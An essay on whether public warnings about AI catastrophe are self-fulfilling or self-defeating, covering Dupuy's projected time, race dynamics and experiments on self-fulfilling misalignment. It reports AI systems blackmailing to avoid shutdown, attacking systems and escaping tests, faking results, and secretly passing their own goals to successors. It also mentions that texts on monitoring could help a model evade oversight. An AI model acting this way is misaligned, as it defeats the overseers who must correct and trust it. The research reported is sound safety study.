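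Slowing down also has commercial costs. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that the companies' pledges worried some of their business customers, and OpenAI says its own pause was expensive. The slowdown was not large, either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) cites a group that found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

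The motives should become easier to tell apart when caution and profit conflict. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. If Anthropic extends it while a competitor releases a better model, profit will be a poor explanation. Resuming on schedule would prove little, since the company may have finished the security work.

### If nothing worse happens

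If several years pass without an AI catastrophe, Delangue could say there was never any danger, Amodei could say the precautions worked, and someone with McNamara's view could say everybody was lucky. As with Y2K, it would be hard to tell from the lack of a catastrophe alone which of the first two explanations was right.

The July incident left better evidence than most averted disasters do, because researchers can repeat part of it. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding computer systems. Adding the instructions and software that its public products use could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If agents keep breaking out in such tests without safeguards but rarely do with them, people will have good reason to credit the safeguards when no break-ins occur. If newer, more capable agents stop trying even without safeguards, the danger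 was probably specific to how OpenAI trained the earlier models. Neither result would show whether a takeover had been likely.

Other incidents can also serve as warnings if companies report them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. It wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under European rules but that future incidents may not be.

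When AI agents can alter their own records, reported incidents might become rarer because the systems are safer or because they have become better at hiding incidents. Hurricanes and power stations can't hide incidents, so the second explanation never applied to them. A falling count of AI incidents would be reassuring only if people other than the developer could check it.

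## Warnings that help cause what they warn of

A warning can also make the catastrophe it warns of more likely. Jaspers warned that certainty of war brings war nearer, as does certainty of peace. Dupuy points out that if disaster follows, it proves the optimists wrong but the doomsayers right, and the doomsayers may then get credit for foreseeing something they helped to cause.

In *Vom Ursprung und Ziel der Geschichte* ("On the Origin and Goal of History", 1949), Jaspers wrote that no forecast is harmless, because what people think possible affects what they do. He objected to certainty in forecasts but still wanted people to make them, because forecasts show people what could happen and give them something to plan for.

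### Two forecasts, both correct

Suppose the chance of war is 10 percent if the official forecast is below 50 percent, and 80 percent otherwise, because a government that expects war mobilises and its neighbours mobilise in reply. An official forecast of either 10 percent or 80 percent would then be correct. Both numbers are fixed points, like the newspaper's several correct forecasts of a bank run, so whoever publishes the forecast helps determine how likely war is.

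Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't reliably lead them to choose the forecast that makes war less likely. It does here, because the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the lower forecast and 0.16 for the higher one. But if the higher probability were 95 percent, its penalty would drop below 0.05, and a forecaster who cared only about the score would choose it even though it makes war more likely.

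This example covers only people who are certain of war. To include the careless optimists, suppose a forecast below 5 percent leads governments to neglect diplomacy.

| Announced chance of war | Actual chance of war |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 40% |
| 5% to just under 50% | 10% |
| 50% or more | 80% |

The forecasts of 10 and 80 percent are still correct, but "there will be no war" now defeats itself. The safest forecast is also correct, and it fits the constant alertness that Jaspers recommended. This result depends on the invented numbers in the table, and nobody knows the equivalent numbers for AI.

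Warnings about AI could increase the danger by drawing people into a race to build it, by persuading others to give up, or by teaching AI systems how people expect them to behave.

### Recruiting for the race

Several founders of the leading AI companies had taken the early warnings seriously. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute.

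In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became public through a lawsuit. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, justifies itself similarly, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, companies that care about safety should be among those at the front.

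The forum discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* links to a 2023 post by Altman. In it, he credited Yudkowsky, who had been trying to prevent a catastrophe, with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's 2015 email has the same structure as the war example. Someone who expects a careless rival to build dangerous AI has more reason to build it than someone who expects everyone else to hold back, because they want to get there first. They then become the rival that others worry about. Altman predicted that AI development wouldn't stop, and OpenAI helped make that prediction come true.

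Governments may reason in the same way. Another possible example from the forum discussion is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He warned that superintelligence was close and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The order of events doesn't show that the essays caused the recommendation, since the commission had many other reasons to worry about China.

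The founders' statements are good evidence that warnings influenced who built AI and when they started, but much weaker evidence that AI would have arrived later without them. By 2015 Google was already investing heavily in neural networks, which had begun to outperform older methods at recognising images and speech, and a profitable technology does not need warnings to attract investment. Altman's praise of Yudkowsky was also partly a provocation, and a founder may enjoy crediting his critics with his success.

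Warnings may reduce the overall danger even if they speed up development. Suppose that without warnings there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds a dangerous system and a 40 percent chance that such a system causes a catastrophe, for a total risk of 20 percent. Suppose also that warnings raise the first figure to 70 percent by attracting builders and lower the second to 25 percent by making builders more careful. The total risk then falls to 17.5 percent. If the second figure fell only to 30 percent, the total would rise to 21 percent, and the warnings would have backfired. An argument that warnings backfired therefore has to show both that they attracted builders and that they didn't make builders careful enough to offset the added risk.

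Other critics say that talk of doom is marketing, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to destroy the world gets attention from customers and investors. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to obtain rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Such rules could lock in the leading companies, and warnings that AI is too dangerous for anyone to have would then have helped concentrate control of it in those companies.

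But companies have not consistently behaved as if they wanted such rules. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train and so would have spared most small competitors. Many of the best-known warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Yudkowsky wrote about the danger long before there was an industry, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. A warning that helps sell a product can still be true. People have good reason to check the companies' claims against independent evidence, but they can infer little about the size of the danger from the marketing motive.

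### Giving up

Jaspers thought that false certainty about the course of history paralyses people who dislike the outcome they expect. He listed forgetting, indifference and resignation to a supposedly inevitable future among the dangers of his own time. But he called fear a ground for hope, because people who are afraid have not yet given up.

In an announcement dated April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky said his institute's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He thought survival very unlikely and suggested that people measure their work by how much it improved the odds. Some readers answered that the message would demoralise the people whose help was needed. Three years later Yudkowsky and Soares published a book that asked governments to ban superintelligence, so he, at least, had not given up campaigning. This isn't much evidence about his readers, because people who despair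 and change jobs rarely write about it.

Resignation usually rests on bad reasoning. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 95 percent to 94 is worth as much as cutting it from 5 to 4. The claim that the danger is large is separate from the claim that effort makes no difference, and Yudkowsky's advice to count improvements in the odds was an attempt to keep the two separate. Psychologists' experiments on frightening messages mostly concern other subjects, and the evidence on whether people who hear AI warnings confuse the two claims is anecdotal.

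People can also resign themselves to the earlier step of building the technology, as Altman did in a 2015 email. He had given up on stopping AI but not on a good outcome, and he responded by starting a company. This kind of resignation may be the more dangerous of the two, because it leads some people to build the technology and others to do nothing to stop it.

Jaspers also warned that some predictions are statements of what the speaker intends to do. His example was Hitler's announcement that a war would mean the end of the Jews in Europe. The comparison with AI companies concerns only grammar, but when a company spends billions of dollars on superhuman AI and predicts that it will arrive in a few years, part of its prediction is a plan. Listeners can oppose a plan more easily than something they think is inevitable. Conditional wording ("at the present rate of investment, if no government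 intervenes") avoids much of this problem because it names conditions that listeners could try to change.

### When the AI reads the warning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then teach it to act as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. The pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers, research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers, and presumably most of the warnings in this debate.

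Alexander Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) suggests that if a model learns to predict blog posts saying that powerful models will probably have bad goals, it may become more likely to adopt bad goals. This is called **self-fulfilling misalignment**, where a misaligned system is one that acts against its developers' intentions. Turner, who works at Google DeepMind, has also called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

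A language model gets some of its dispositions from the text it is trained on, so warnings about AI may partly create the thing they warn about. Jonah and the economists of 1954 did not face this difficulty. Jonah spoke to the people in danger, and God, who was going to destroy the city, learned nothing about himself from the sermon. The voters in Herbert Simon's paper read forecasts of their own behaviour, but they already had political opinions, and the poll only affected how they acted on those opinions.

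Belief also matters less. A rumour of a petrol shortage fulfils itself only if drivers believe it, whereas a model could pick up a pattern from a novel that nobody offered as true. A single forecaster's p(doom) makes little difference either, because the model encounters so much other writing about AI.

### What happened when researchers changed the texts

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). These models are small by current standards. They were pretrained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained on another 50 billion tokens of higher quality in a stage called midtraining.

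Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they removed documents that a list of terms flagged as being about AI or sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which made up about 9 percent of the pretraining text. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents described AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well in high-stakes situations for the other.

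The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option always offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Another AI model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In a question based on *AI 2027*, the AI must design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

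| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| AI texts removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The result most relevant to people who publish warnings is that adding texts about misbehaviour had a small effect. Misaligned choices rose by six percentage points, to 51 percent, on questions that resembled the added documents, and didn't rise on the others. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so 51 percent hardly shows a preference for misaligned options.

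After post-training, though, the model that had seen extra misbehaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to suppress. But some models that saw the bad examples only near the end of pretraining stayed worse after post-training. The benefit of good examples lasted better. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen them chose misaligned options 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

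Removing the AI texts helped a good deal, which is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so the comparison can't show whether the harm came from researchers' warnings, from films or from ordinary news. A model trained on little text about AI may also have learned less about what an AI was supposed to do in these situations.

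The study has other limits, most of which Tice and colleagues state. The models were too weak to carry out tasks, so they only answered questions with two options. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers did only one run of each kind. The post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use, and its safety examples mostly concerned people misusing AI.

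### Later experiments

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same hypothesis. The effects of the added documents tended to fade after the models were trained in reasoning, and there was no clear improvement in more realistic conversations and tasks. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI improved behaviour about as much as documents about aligned AI did. One explanation is that both kinds mainly make a model more familiar with the difference between aligned and misaligned AI, which later training can build on. If so, a warning that describes misbehaviour clearly might even be useful training material.

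Anthropic's evidence comes from larger models and received much more publicity. In 2025 the company reported that its Claude models, and others, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, while the blackmail test required the model to use software tools. The researchers think that the model, lacking guidance, treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They write that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. One clue is that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

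They then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well. In related tests, the improvement from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

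Anthropic was less cautious when it explained the behaviour in public. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company attributing the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." Euronews put the claim in its headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). But Kutasov and colleagues added good stories and did not remove bad ones, so the improvement doesn't show that bad stories caused the behaviour. Another of their remedies used no stories. It consisted of 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and it worked at least as well on a set of similar tests. These results support the idea that the safety training had a gap, but they don't show what filled it.

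Documents added to a model's training can influence what it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on identical examples of good behaviour, but the models ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about the principles behind that behaviour.

This influence may not last. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 cases in which both principles led to the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, the largest charter-trained model followed the charter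 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the training cases, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit, the same kind of model followed the charter in only 13 percent of these conflicts, despite having read 190 million tokens about it.

Models also had trouble applying rules they had only read about. Two of the charter's clauses never came up in the practice cases. Reading about them raised the largest model's compliance from 19 to 53 percent and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

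None of these documents was about AI catastrophe, and the charter experiment covered only a few model families, mostly with one run per condition. Still, if 164 examples can undo the effect of a small library of virtuous texts, further training can probably undo much of the effect of sinister ones. A few alarming essays are therefore unlikely to permanently shape a model's character. The result also gives developers reason to doubt that virtuous texts will be enough.

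The problem could grow. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tests documents in favour of animal welfare, cites in an appendix the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's worry about models that come to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. Most of what people have written about superhuman AIs is much darker than what they have written about chatbots. Results from small models may therefore understate the effect in the systems that matter most.

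The wording of a warning may matter too. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *Negation neglect*, on models that fail to learn the negations in their training documents. If a model can miss a "not", it might also miss an "unless", and learn a conditional warning about AI as a plain description of what AIs do. Researchers could test this by training models on the same warnings with and without their conditions.

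### Keep quiet, filter, or write something better?

These experiments give very little support to withholding warnings. To get their six-point rise, Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly the length of 40,000 books, to a collection much smaller than those the leading companies use. One more essay can't matter much compared with that, unless thousands of others quote it. A commenter on Turner's essay likewise argued that self-censorship would be too small to make a difference among trillions of tokens. Another feared that people would use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who speculated about evil AI.

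Silence would also have a drawback, since warnings led OpenAI to build its monitoring system, and a warning prompted the tests of self-fulfilling misalignment. Silence also could not remove what people have already written, including a century of stories about robots.

Filtering is more practical because a developer can keep a text out of training while people can still read it. One commenter on Turner's essay wanted websites that discuss misalignment to make it harder for AI companies to collect their pages. But removing all discussion of AI is crude, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment it worked less well than leaving everything in and adding examples of AI behaving well. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

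A narrower filter makes more sense for texts that could help a model misbehave. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which a model might use to work out when people are watching. The danger there comes from the useful information in the texts, and would exist even if no model ever imitated a villain.

The evidence is strongest for adding texts. Many of the helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment described an AI that considered the misaligned option, explained why it was tempting or harmful, and then chose the aligned one. A model can apparently learn from texts that present both a danger and a way to avoid it, as a good conditional warning does for people.

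Adding texts lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and developers can do most of this late in training without starting again. But Baines and colleagues' results suggest that even a small fraction of conflicting examples in later training can undermine the texts' effect. Developers also can't check whether the texts have worked by asking the model. After the 164 profit-seeking examples, the models in the shipping experiment still recited the charter and said they preferred following rules to making money, but they assigned most of the crews by price.

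## Does projected time help those who warn about AI?

Dupuy wrote a history of cybernetics, the mid-century movement that tried to explain minds as machines, but he doesn't seem to have applied projected time to an AI catastrophe. Neither does Alexei Grinbaum, the physicist and philosopher who wrote with him about climate change, although in 2004 they proposed a similar method for assessing nanotechnology. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024), Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis suggest extending to language models the precautions that biologists take with research that could also help someone make a weapon. These precautions are ordinary risk management and don't require a special account of time.

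An opinion article in The Jordan Times comes slightly closer. It credits Dupuy with noticing early this century that the ambitions of robotics, nanotechnology and AI had changed. The article argues that researchers in these fields no longer aim to dominate nature and would rather be surprised by what a "black-box" model does. If so, AI is an awkward subject for a prophet. Noah knew that a flood was coming, but if even the builders of AI expect surprises, nobody can say in advance what form an AI disaster would take.

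An AI catastrophe may not happen on a particular date. In 2022 Dupuy wrote that people should perhaps fear a long worsening of present ills more than one great catastrophe. Some AI researchers similarly worry that people will hand over decisions to machines bit by bit until they can't take them back. Noah's way of warning, mourning the victims in advance, would be harder to use for a disaster this gradual.

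Other writers treat warnings about AI as a kind of prophecy without using Dupuy's theory. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same six stages in religious prophecies and in stories about superintelligence: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. But these stages don't show whether a warning is true, since an accurate flood warning has several of them. Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 failed dates for the end of the world, which is a good reason to distrust people who name dates. However, the list could only contain failures, because nobody would have survived to record a correct date.

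Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. They call doomsday scenarios "highly performative" because they suggest that time is running out and so attract attention from journalists and politicians. They also borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint about a "radical foreshortening of the conditional" in writing on new technologies, where a writer begins with "if this became possible" and is soon discussing what to do about it as though it were on its way. Nordmann considers this a mistake, but Dupuy recommends doing it on purpose.

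Someone who wanted to use Dupuy's method to warn about AI would have to defend four premises:

1. People fail to act on the danger because they don't really believe in it.
2. A future announced as real moves people more than a conditional warning.
3. Everyone whose behaviour matters can adopt the same announced future.
4. The method still works when people know about it.

### Disbelief, competition or disagreement

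Surveys suggest that many people take the danger seriously. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In a June 2025 YouGov survey, 43 percent of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. That October, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 Americans in which 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

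Dupuy could reply that survey answers are only words. A researcher who puts a 10 percent chance on extinction and goes back to work on a faster model looks much like Bergson before 1914, to whom the war seemed both probable and impossible. People can give such an answer without acting on it, so surveys can't show whether they believe in a catastrophe in the sense that interests Dupuy.

But people may also believe in the danger and still have reasons to build AI, as Altman did when he co-founded OpenAI. A voter may be just as convinced but have nothing useful to do about it on an ordinary day.

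What makes companies slow down is partial evidence of whether disbelief or competition is the obstacle. If it is disbelief, a vivid experience of the danger should change a company's behaviour even when its rivals carry on, whereas if it is competition, the company should slow down mainly when its rivals do. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 fits the disbelief explanation, because the company acted after an attack by its own agents and didn't wait for anyone else. The events of 30 November fit competition better, since OpenAI's leaders proposed limits within hours of Anthropic's delay. Both explanations probably hold for some companies some of the time. Because the August pause followed a real attack, it is weak evidence that an announced future would have had the same effect.

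Many people who dismiss the danger have heard the argument and think it is wrong. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and in 82 percent of the pairs the two conclusions were incompatible. The two sides disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen. They largely agreed about current facts and seldom differed over values.

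Their main example compares Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs the way spam filters block junk mail. He also thinks breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of faults for a century or more and people would get no second chance. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

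Changing the tense of a warning would not help settle this disagreement. The podcast guests stated 95 percent of their forecasts explicitly but left about a third of their causal claims implicit. A prophet who announces the catastrophe adds another forecast, but LeCun would want to know how it would happen. The guests are not typical of the public, and Koçak and colleagues analysed only what people said, which may differ from their private reasons.

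The first premise is therefore true of some people, but it probably describes the worried public better than the people who build AI, whose reasons are more often disagreement or competition.

### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have tested frightening messages many times, though mostly on health. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Frightening messages changed people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. A typical person in a group given frightening messages therefore scored higher than about 61 percent of people in the comparison groups. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired, which counts against the common claim that it paralyses people.

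The effect was about twice as large when people were also told that they could do something about the danger. This counts against announcing a catastrophe as unavoidable, because such an announcement leaves out that reassurance. The finding fits better with Dupuy's later advice that the prophecy should include hope. But a leaflet with a warning that smoking kills and a helpline number also combines fear with hope, without presenting the future as fixed.

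Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than smoking is, because one person's effort makes so little difference. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the effects of climate change, which increased people's willingness to share climate information more than any other method did, by about 12 percent. But none of the eleven methods increased the effort participants put into a tedious task that would get real trees planted, and the gloomy message reduced it. Some participants may just have been tired or sad by the time they reached the task.

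Another of the eleven methods resembles Dupuy's idea of looking back from the future. Participants wrote a letter for a child close to them to read decades later, explaining what they were doing about the climate. This raised support for climate policies by only 2.6 percent, though that was the largest increase from any of the methods. But participants were describing what they had done to help, and nobody had told them that disaster was certain. If the result supports any of Dupuy's examples, it supports the French plan, which described an attractive future, rather than the story of Noah.

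*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and they remained just as worried about present harms. This answers critics who say that talk of extinction distracts the public from everyday problems with AI. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern rather than effort, and the climate experiment shows that the two can differ greatly.

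These experiments varied how frightening, close or vivid a danger seemed, but none tested the effect of presenting it as inevitable. A danger can be vivid without being inevitable. For example, Université de Bordeaux's *Anthropocène et risque existentiel*, a lesson on existential risk, begins with an exercise in which students close their eyes and imagine a meteorite destroying the Earth, and then a misaligned AI taking power over people's lives. The exercise may make the danger feel real, but it doesn't present either disaster as certain to happen.

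Researchers could test Dupuy's claim directly. One group would read that AI will cause a catastrophe, another that it will do so unless governments act, and a third that people will avoid the catastrophe, barring an accident. The researchers would then measure an action that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator. They would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two of the wordings, or about 4,700 people in all, less than half of Hoes and Gilardi's total.

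Dupuy could object that nobody believes a questionnaire can predict the future, whereas the prophet in his 2020 article is a famous, prestigious person whose word the public takes as true. A null result would therefore not refute his theory, but it would suggest the theory is of little use to people without a prophet's authority. For now, the evidence supports frightening people and telling them what to do, and a conditional warning can do both.

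### One future for rival builders

AI has no prophet whom everyone believes. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about whether AI endangers humanity. Anyone who cites Hinton to announce a fixed future will face an equally distinguished scientist who denies it.

Dupuy's more democratic version replaces the prophet with a group that agrees on its own future. He writes that coordinated behaviour "springs from a shared conception of the future". In *Diabolical Diagramming*, Shores doubts that people who profit from fossil fuels would join such a group, partly because they might expect to escape the consequences. Shores retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men invited to talk about the future of technology. One was building a bunker, and the group spent an hour discussing how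 to control their guards after a collapse had made money worthless.

The objection is weaker for AI in one respect, because a bunker would be little use against a superintelligence trying to kill the people inside. If the gravest warnings are right, AI developers would die with everyone else. But they may think their own safeguards are good enough, or fear that a careless rival will build it first. Even developers who share the same belief about the danger may fail to stop.

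Suppose two companies know that a catastrophe would cost each of them 100 units. The chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if one company races and 35 percent if both do. Without a catastrophe, a company earns 20 units if it races alone and 10 if both race. Each company's expected result is as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 0 | −30 |
| Company races | −16 | −28.5 |

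Both companies believe the danger is real. A company that expects its rival to pause should pause too, because racing would leave it 16 worse off. If it expects its rival to race, it does slightly better by racing. Both outcomes are therefore fixed points, meaning that each one happens if everyone expects it.

A prophecy of doom could make matters worse here, because it implies that somebody will race. An announcement that everyone will pause would help more, provided both companies believed it. Massé's plan worked this way for steelmakers and carmakers, but this approach requires each company to see what the other is doing. If racing alone were worth more than about 43 units, a company would race even while its rival paused. Preventing that would take penalties or inspections, because no shared picture of the future would be enough.

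Governments face the same difficulty, with more secrecy and no court above them. Shores reports that the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas also sees a danger that people may sit back and hope for luck because the method is so hard to put into practice. Dupuy himself accepts that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action".

Shores draws on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze for an alternative that doesn't need everyone's agreement. This model keeps the branching future that Dupuy distrusts, but treats the present as a struggle between people pulling towards different branches. In a sea battle, for instance, each fleet fights for a different future, and neither has won until the end. Deleuze also admired the painter Francis Bacon, who would begin a picture, then throw paint at part of it or smear it with a rag, and let the accident change the rest of the canvas.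 Shores proposes a political equivalent called "diabolical diagramming", in which people without much power disrupt a few well-chosen points and hope the effects spread. The example is a road blockade by the campaign group Extinction Rebellion, planned so that delayed drivers might join in rather than resent it.

Shores anticipates the complaint that leaving the fate of the Earth to chance is reckless, and answers that when catastrophe is very likely, making the outcome less predictable can only lower the risk. This argument depends heavily on the starting odds. Suppose a campaign of disruption has a 20 percent chance of turning the outcome into a coin toss and otherwise changes nothing. A 90 percent chance of catastrophe then falls to 82 percent, but a 15 percent chance rises to 22 percent. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might therefore welcome the disruption, while someone who shares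 Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent should not.

Disruption could also slow one company and let a less careful one take the lead. The Deleuzian model has the advantage of expecting opposition, whereas Dupuy's group has to persuade its opponents first. But campaigners have always fought for laws that powerful companies didn't want, and most of them did so with the ordinary view of time.

### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor model

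Nuclear war suits Dupuy's method better than AI does. The few leaders who could start such a war would also be among its targets, and Hiroshima showed what the weapons can do. A leader who thinks about the catastrophe can decide not to order it.

Projected time might also solve a problem with deterrence. In *MAD Thinking*, Bryar explains Dupuy's point that a minimally rational leader whose country has just suffered a nuclear attack would not order a suicidal counterattack, so threatening one isn't credible. Dupuy therefore places the war itself in the future, where it can frighten people without a credible threat.

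AI doesn't need this solution because, if the warnings are right, building the system would cause the catastrophe, whatever its builders wanted or had threatened to do. People doubt whether the danger exists, but they don't have to wonder whether anyone would be willing to carry it out. The temptations also differ, since a nuclear first strike gains nothing if the other side can still retaliate, while a company can earn money from a new model the day it comes out, long before anything goes wrong.

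*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A country that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This threat would be easier to believe than a nuclear one, because sabotaging a data centre isn't suicidal. But it works only if rivals can tell in time what a project is for, and a country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work or speed it up.

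Dupuy describes a similar danger in *The War That Must Not Occur*. Nuclear strategists call it preemption, and he calls it retaliation in advance, because one side responds to a possible attack as if it had already happened. The strategist treats a future catastrophe as real, much as Dupuy asks people to do, and this makes him more likely to start the war. A company reasons the same way when it builds a dangerous system because it is sure a rival will.

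Dupuy gives much of the credit for peace in Europe to a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It lasted more than thirty years, until the United States and Russia withdrew in 2019 after accusing each other of cheating. Dupuy points out that nobody can tell whether an approaching ballistic missile carries a nuclear warhead until it lands, which is why Russia says it will treat any such missile as nuclear. The treaty avoided this problem by banning the missiles whatever they carried.

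A treaty on AI would face a similar problem, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. Negotiators could learn from the missile treaty and limit something inspectors can count, such as large clusters of chips. This would give rival governments some of the assurance that the companies in the table lacked, and they would not have to agree about the metaphysics of time, or even about how likely the catastrophe is.

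### A ruse that works best unnoticed

In the 2020 article, Dupuy calls the lone prophet's method a ruse. He adds that if the chosen future is good or avoids a disaster, nobody will think to suspect the prophet once it arrives. In his account, the prophet has taken "a metaphysical detour" to do good.

Such a prophet can correctly predict what happens and still deceive his listeners about how he knows it and whether they had a choice. A good outcome doesn't remove the second deception, because people who believe they can't affect the future can't decide for themselves which future they want, and the prophet has decided for them. Anyone who warns about AI and cares about public debate on it should find this troubling even if the method works.

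Projected time probably wouldn't work for long as a tactic. Dupuy has explained the method in several books, and people who warn about AI discuss their tactics on podcasts and public forums. A sceptic would soon find the explanation and use it to dismiss every warning, including the honest ones. Thelot's comparison with religious prophecy would also become much harder to answer if the people giving the warnings had said they were imitating prophets.

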